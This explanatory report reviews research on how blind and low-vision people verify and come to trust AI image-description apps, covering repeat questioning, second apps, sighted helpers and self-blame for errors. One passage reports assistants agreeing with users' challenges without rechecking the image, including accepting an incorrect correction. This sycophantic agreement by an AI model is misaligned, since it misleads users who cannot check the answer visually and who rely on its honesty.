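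Prior knowledge can also lead a user to doubt a true description. When Be My AI described a vending machine in a school's staff room, the participant was suspicious because none of the other schools they had worked in had one there. A colleague confirmed that the machine was real. A mistaken mental map is a more serious problem. A blind person in their seventies who helped design the trackpad map had held one of a familiar campus for years, until the researchers traced the layout on the person's palm and "completely overturned" it. Someone with a mistaken map could reject a correct description with complete confidence.

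### Asking again

Some people repeat a question or take another picture and trust an answer that stays the same. One participant in the study by Sakib and colleagues usually takes three or four photos from different angles and believes an object is a bottle if the app gives that answer three times. One participant interviewed by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues does this with colours, especially blacks, greys and navies.

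A new angle can remove glare or bring a hidden label into view, so this method catches errors that depend on a particular frame. It is less useful against a false association that affects every view of the room. It also takes time. One person interviewed by Xie and colleagues estimated that stopping to take and check photos could turn a ten-minute task into a half-hour one.

Asking an AI tool again doesn't always produce a consistent answer. A blind job applicant in the survey by Silverman and colleagues had to take a test based on pictures and used ChatGPT to find out what they showed. The descriptions kept changing, which showed that the tool was unreliable but not which description was right. The applicant thought this might be why they didn't get the job.

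The response to a challenge is even harder to interpret. Be My AI told one person that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90. When he asked whether the price was actually $69.99, the app gave the correct price. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues point out that it may have agreed with him without rechecking the picture. In the interviews by Alharbi and colleagues, Be My AI called a white cane a hiking pole and kept calling it that after its owner asked whether it was a white cane. A model can accept a correct challenge, reject a correct one or, as ChatGPT did with the spray bottles, accept an incorrect one, so its response is poor evidence about the object.

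Sakib and colleagues are more optimistic about this kind of conversation. One of their participants liked being able to ask "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and hear that on closer inspection it was maroon. The researchers see this as a way for users to contest errors and regain control. It may be, but a user who can't see the shirt has no way to tell whether the new answer is a correction or another guess.

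Breaking a request into smaller questions has similar limits. One participant in the diary study thought this was the only way to be sure an answer was entirely correct. Separate questions can reveal contradictions, and in tests they often led LLaVA-1.5 to reject objects it had invented in a longer description. But a model can also repeat an error from the description when asked about it separately.

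### A second app or device

A second app is most useful when it relies on different evidence. One person interviewed by Sakib and colleagues scans a can's barcode first, then checks whether the AI's description matches it. If they disagree, the barcode is much more likely to be right. In the study by Alharbi and colleagues, one participant compared an app's reading of college letters with that of a portable scanner. Another asked Be My AI to read the extension number on their office phone, then dialled it and found that it was wrong because they reached the school counsellor's line.

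These checks can be slow, and some are impossible. One participant needed about six minutes to find the barcode on an item from a Mexican shop, and Seeing AI still couldn't identify the product. The person who wanted a second opinion on the buttons of a grill couldn't use Seeing AI because the buttons had symbols instead of words.

When two apps disagree, the user may still not know what is there. TapTapSee and Seeing AI gave one person conflicting descriptions of a room, which left them wondering whether an object was a clock, a hat or neither. If both had described a clock, the user would probably have believed it, but apps that run on the same or similar models can make the same mistake. A barcode or phone call can't confirm that there is a chair in the corner, so a second app can usually check for furniture only by using another picture.

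### A sighted person

Sighted people can check almost any visual claim, including whether something is absent. Alharbi and colleagues found that blind users arrange in advance for a relative or friend to help with important matters, but check minor ones when somebody happens to be nearby. One participant doesn't fully trust the app to tell them what colour their shirt is, so they sometimes ask the driver who picks them up.

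These conversations can also help users judge later answers. By comparing results with a sighted partner, one participant learned that text recognition did badly on colourful packaging, and could then be more careful with such packaging when alone. This is much more useful than a general feeling that the app is sometimes wrong.

The drawbacks of asking a person include waiting, giving up some independence and sharing private information. Hanuschock and Silverman asked description users how they would prefer to read sensitive material. Sixty per cent preferred AI to a human reader if the tool didn't save or share the images. If it shared them with a technology company, the figure fell to 17 per cent for disabled users and 28 per cent for nondisabled ones. A user may therefore want a bank letter read exactly right but prefer not to show it to anyone.

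A human check can also fail if the helper sees only part of the scene. The person who found nothing behind the woman in the photo could rule out an object in the frame, but not one beyond its edge. Xie and colleagues propose that an app could let users forward a doubtful description to a sighted assistant, who would probably need less time to check it than to write one. They haven't tested this, and users would forward a description only if they suspected a mistake, so the assistant would never check an invented but believable object, such as a chair.

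### How much a mistake would matter

People check more when a mistake could hurt them. One participant interviewed by Sakib and colleagues would double-check anything to do with medicine, but didn't care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi. Participants interviewed by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues likewise generally trusted Be My AI to identify food or clothes, but were warier of using it to find things or move about. One would use it alone in an unfamiliar area by day but not at night. Several wanted a sighted person to confirm its answers about medication.

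In 2017, Ali Abdolrahmani and colleagues studied how blind people respond to errors from indoor navigation aids. According to Alharbi and colleagues' summary, they accepted low-risk mistakes but not ones that could bring social stigma, such as mistaking the men's toilet for the women's. Users may find such an error worse than a minor injury.

It makes sense to check a description more carefully when more is at stake, but the user has to know the stakes beforehand. Someone who doesn't mind confusing Coke with Pepsi might care a lot about confusing Coke with Diet Coke. An invented chair is harmless to a visitor who only wants to know whether a colleague is in, but the visitor may later decide to sit down and wait, and by then may take it for granted that the chair is there.

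Some people also trust an app because of how they think it works. One participant in the diary study assumed that Be My AI reported only what was on a package and wouldn't invent information. Another, a first-time user of this kind of app, had no problem trusting AI, partly because she was getting good results. These are the clearest signs of overtrust in the interviews. Other users were much more sceptical. One person told Alharbi and colleagues that these apps interpret rather than see on a blind person's behalf, and that blind people know some of what the apps report is wrong.

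### Blaming the photo

When a description is wrong, users often suspect their own camera work. One participant in the study by Sakib and colleagues called the problem "garbage in, garbage out" because the app couldn't tell her what the object was if the lighting or distance was wrong. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues sometimes wondered whether inaccurate results had more to do with their own picture-taking than with the app.

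Sakib and colleagues call this a pervasive "self-blame bias", which is a strong conclusion to draw from six interviews. The self-blame is also partly justified, because poor photos do cause errors. In the product-photo tests by Garg and colleagues, GPT-4.1 did far worse on faulty photos than on clear ones, although most of the faulty ones were good enough for a human. A user who blames a blurred photo may therefore be right about what triggered the error but still too forgiving of the model.

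Users who blame themselves for an assistant's errors can think it is more accurate than it is. Suppose it gives 20 wrong answers in 100, and the user notices ten but attributes six of those to bad camera work. The user then blames the assistant for only four errors and may think it is 96 per cent accurate when it has a good view. This belief does little harm while users expect many of their own pictures to be poor, but it becomes dangerous when they have reason to think the view is clear, because a model can also describe a chair that isn't there in a bright, well-framed room.

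Apps contribute to the problem by giving feedback that people can't use. Be My AI told one participant interviewed by Xie and colleagues that her picture was blurry and asked her to put the label in the frame, but she didn't know how. Blind and low-vision people in the American Foundation for the Blind's survey made better camera guidance their main request. A live assistant that tells the user to pan right should help, but it may also make users more confident that whatever they hear next is correct.

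Not all blind users blame themselves for an AI system's errors. One participant, discussing errors that AI systems make about people of different races, had no interest in an explanation and wanted the developers to fix the system.

### Carrying on, cutting back and giving up

Most of the people in these studies kept using the tools and checked some of the answers. In Hanuschock and Silverman's survey, 51 per cent of the blind and low-vision description users used AI descriptions at least once a day. The benefits people reported help explain why they kept using the tools. Seven of the 14 people Xie and colleagues interviewed felt that Be My AI improved their awareness of their surroundings. One woman valued being able to ask follow-up questions and work out a picture by herself, which she couldn't do before the app existed. A user in the diary study learned from a photo that another plane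 was parked beside hers, which she had never found out this way before.

*Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (2024) is an earlier interview study of 14 people who had chosen to make Be My AI part of their daily lives and had used it for at least two months. They may be the same people as in the later study. The paper concludes that the app had made possible uses that earlier AI tools couldn't support. In one example, from a public post on X in the app's first months, a cook photographed three eggs in a frying pan and asked whether there was any shell in them. Be My AI reported a small piece near the broken yolk. The answer was useful even if it might be wrong, because it gave the cook a specific place to check by touch.

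Learning about unexpected objects is one of the greatest benefits of a scene description, and also the hardest to separate from hallucination. A man told Xie and colleagues that Be My AI gave him "unexpected information about things that I didn't even know were there". Sighted people get that kind of information all the time. But someone who hears about an unexpected object has no prior knowledge to compare it with, so a real plant in the corner and an invented one would be equally new to him.

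Other users keep the tool but stop using it for certain tasks. One survey respondent asked an AI tool to read the directions on a tube of skin medicine, and it told them to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". They decided not to use AI for such tasks for now and to always confirm with a human. The error was an invented or misread instruction, not a hallucinated object. It was easy to catch because the tube contained no tablets, but a plausible wrong dose would have been much harder to notice.

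Finding an invented object can make a user doubt the rest of the description. One participant interviewed by Sakib and colleagues had found that AI sometimes "will make up things that aren't there", which made her very hesitant. The researchers write that hallucinations destroy trust entirely because users can't tell which part of a description is real. But this participant still used AI, and when it behaved oddly with a document or money, she called a human volunteer instead.

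*SceneScout* is a prototype that describes street-view photos so that blind people can explore a route before travelling. Jain, Findlater and Gleason (2025) tested it with ten blind and low-vision people, who learned visual details that they couldn't get from other tools. But the participants hesitated to trust it fully because its descriptions were vague about locations and included unsupported assumptions about the surroundings. They had good reason to hesitate, since only 72 per cent of the descriptions were accurate, and many of the errors were plausible additions, misread text or misplaced features. Users at home can't touch or listen to a distant street, so they have very few ways to check the descriptions.

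People also return to human help for reasons other than false objects. Eight of the 14 Be My AI users turned to sighted assistants for help the app couldn't give, especially with aiming the camera. One recalled a helper telling her to turn on the lights, but she thought an AI tool would only have described a dark room. A count of users who go back to volunteers would therefore overstate the effect of hallucinations on trust.

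There is much less evidence about people who give up altogether. Liu, Dua and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some visually impaired people said they would respond to a navigation aid's error by putting the device away, without deciding whether it was at fault. Their answers show how quickly a person might abandon a tool while walking, but the question was hypothetical. The co-designer of the trackpad map tried Gemini Live on a familiar campus and "got totally disoriented", complaining that it described points along a line without conveying the whole area. The co-designer still went on to help build a tool that used AI differently.

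The interviews can't measure how many people abandon these apps, because the researchers recruited current or recent users. The American Foundation for the Blind also surveyed only people who used AI at least occasionally. Someone who tried a live assistant once, walked towards a door that wasn't there and deleted the app would be unlikely to appear in any of these studies.

### Errors missing from the reports

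The survey asked users whether a mistake in an AI description had ever hurt them or made their life harder. Sixty-one of the 290 blind and low-vision users (21 per cent) said yes, compared with 29 of the 332 sighted users (9 per cent). Hanuschock and Silverman suggest this is because blind people can't confirm descriptions by sight and may use them for more serious tasks. How often people use descriptions probably matters too. Blind and low-vision users were more than five times as likely as sighted users to use them daily, but only a little over twice as likely to report harm, so they may have reported fewer harmful mistakes per description than sighted users did.

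That could mean they used the tools more skilfully or noticed fewer of the mistakes, but the survey can't show which. It also doesn't count hallucinated objects separately, so the 21 per cent includes wrong medicine instructions, errors on tax forms and anything else respondents considered harmful.

Disabled users, most of them blind or with low vision, also rated descriptions slightly higher than nondisabled users did, with 68 per cent calling them mostly or extremely accurate, compared with 59 per cent. They rated automatic captions lower than nondisabled users did. Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people are better at detecting errors in captions than in visual descriptions.

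This is plausible, but the groups aren't comparable. Only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing, so most of the others could hear when a caption was wrong, while 290 of the 458 disabled description users were blind or had low vision. The ratings fit a simpler explanation, that people are more critical of output they can check. They don't prove it, because the two groups also used descriptions for different tasks, and the nine-point gap is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

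A favourable rating may not mean that the tool helped. In the lab part of the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, participants could give Be My AI one-word feedback while looking for an exit. One answered "helpful" although she hadn't found the door from its descriptions alone. The researchers suggest that some people wanted to be positive about the technology they were testing. Such politeness would raise reported trust without changing how people act in a real building.

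The most serious gap is that people can't report errors they never noticed. Participants in Hong and Kacorri's home experiment missed about half of the wrong labels. Users may also fail to trace the consequences of some errors back to the app. For example, someone who becomes ill after following a misread cooking time might blame the food.

Users can't report errors they don't notice, so other kinds of evidence that draw on their reports can miss those errors too. Hildebrandt describes how a questionnaire with 106 participants helped researchers choose realistic tasks for one set of model tests. That is a good way to find problems users know about, but it wouldn't have revealed a hallucinated chair that nobody ever looked for.
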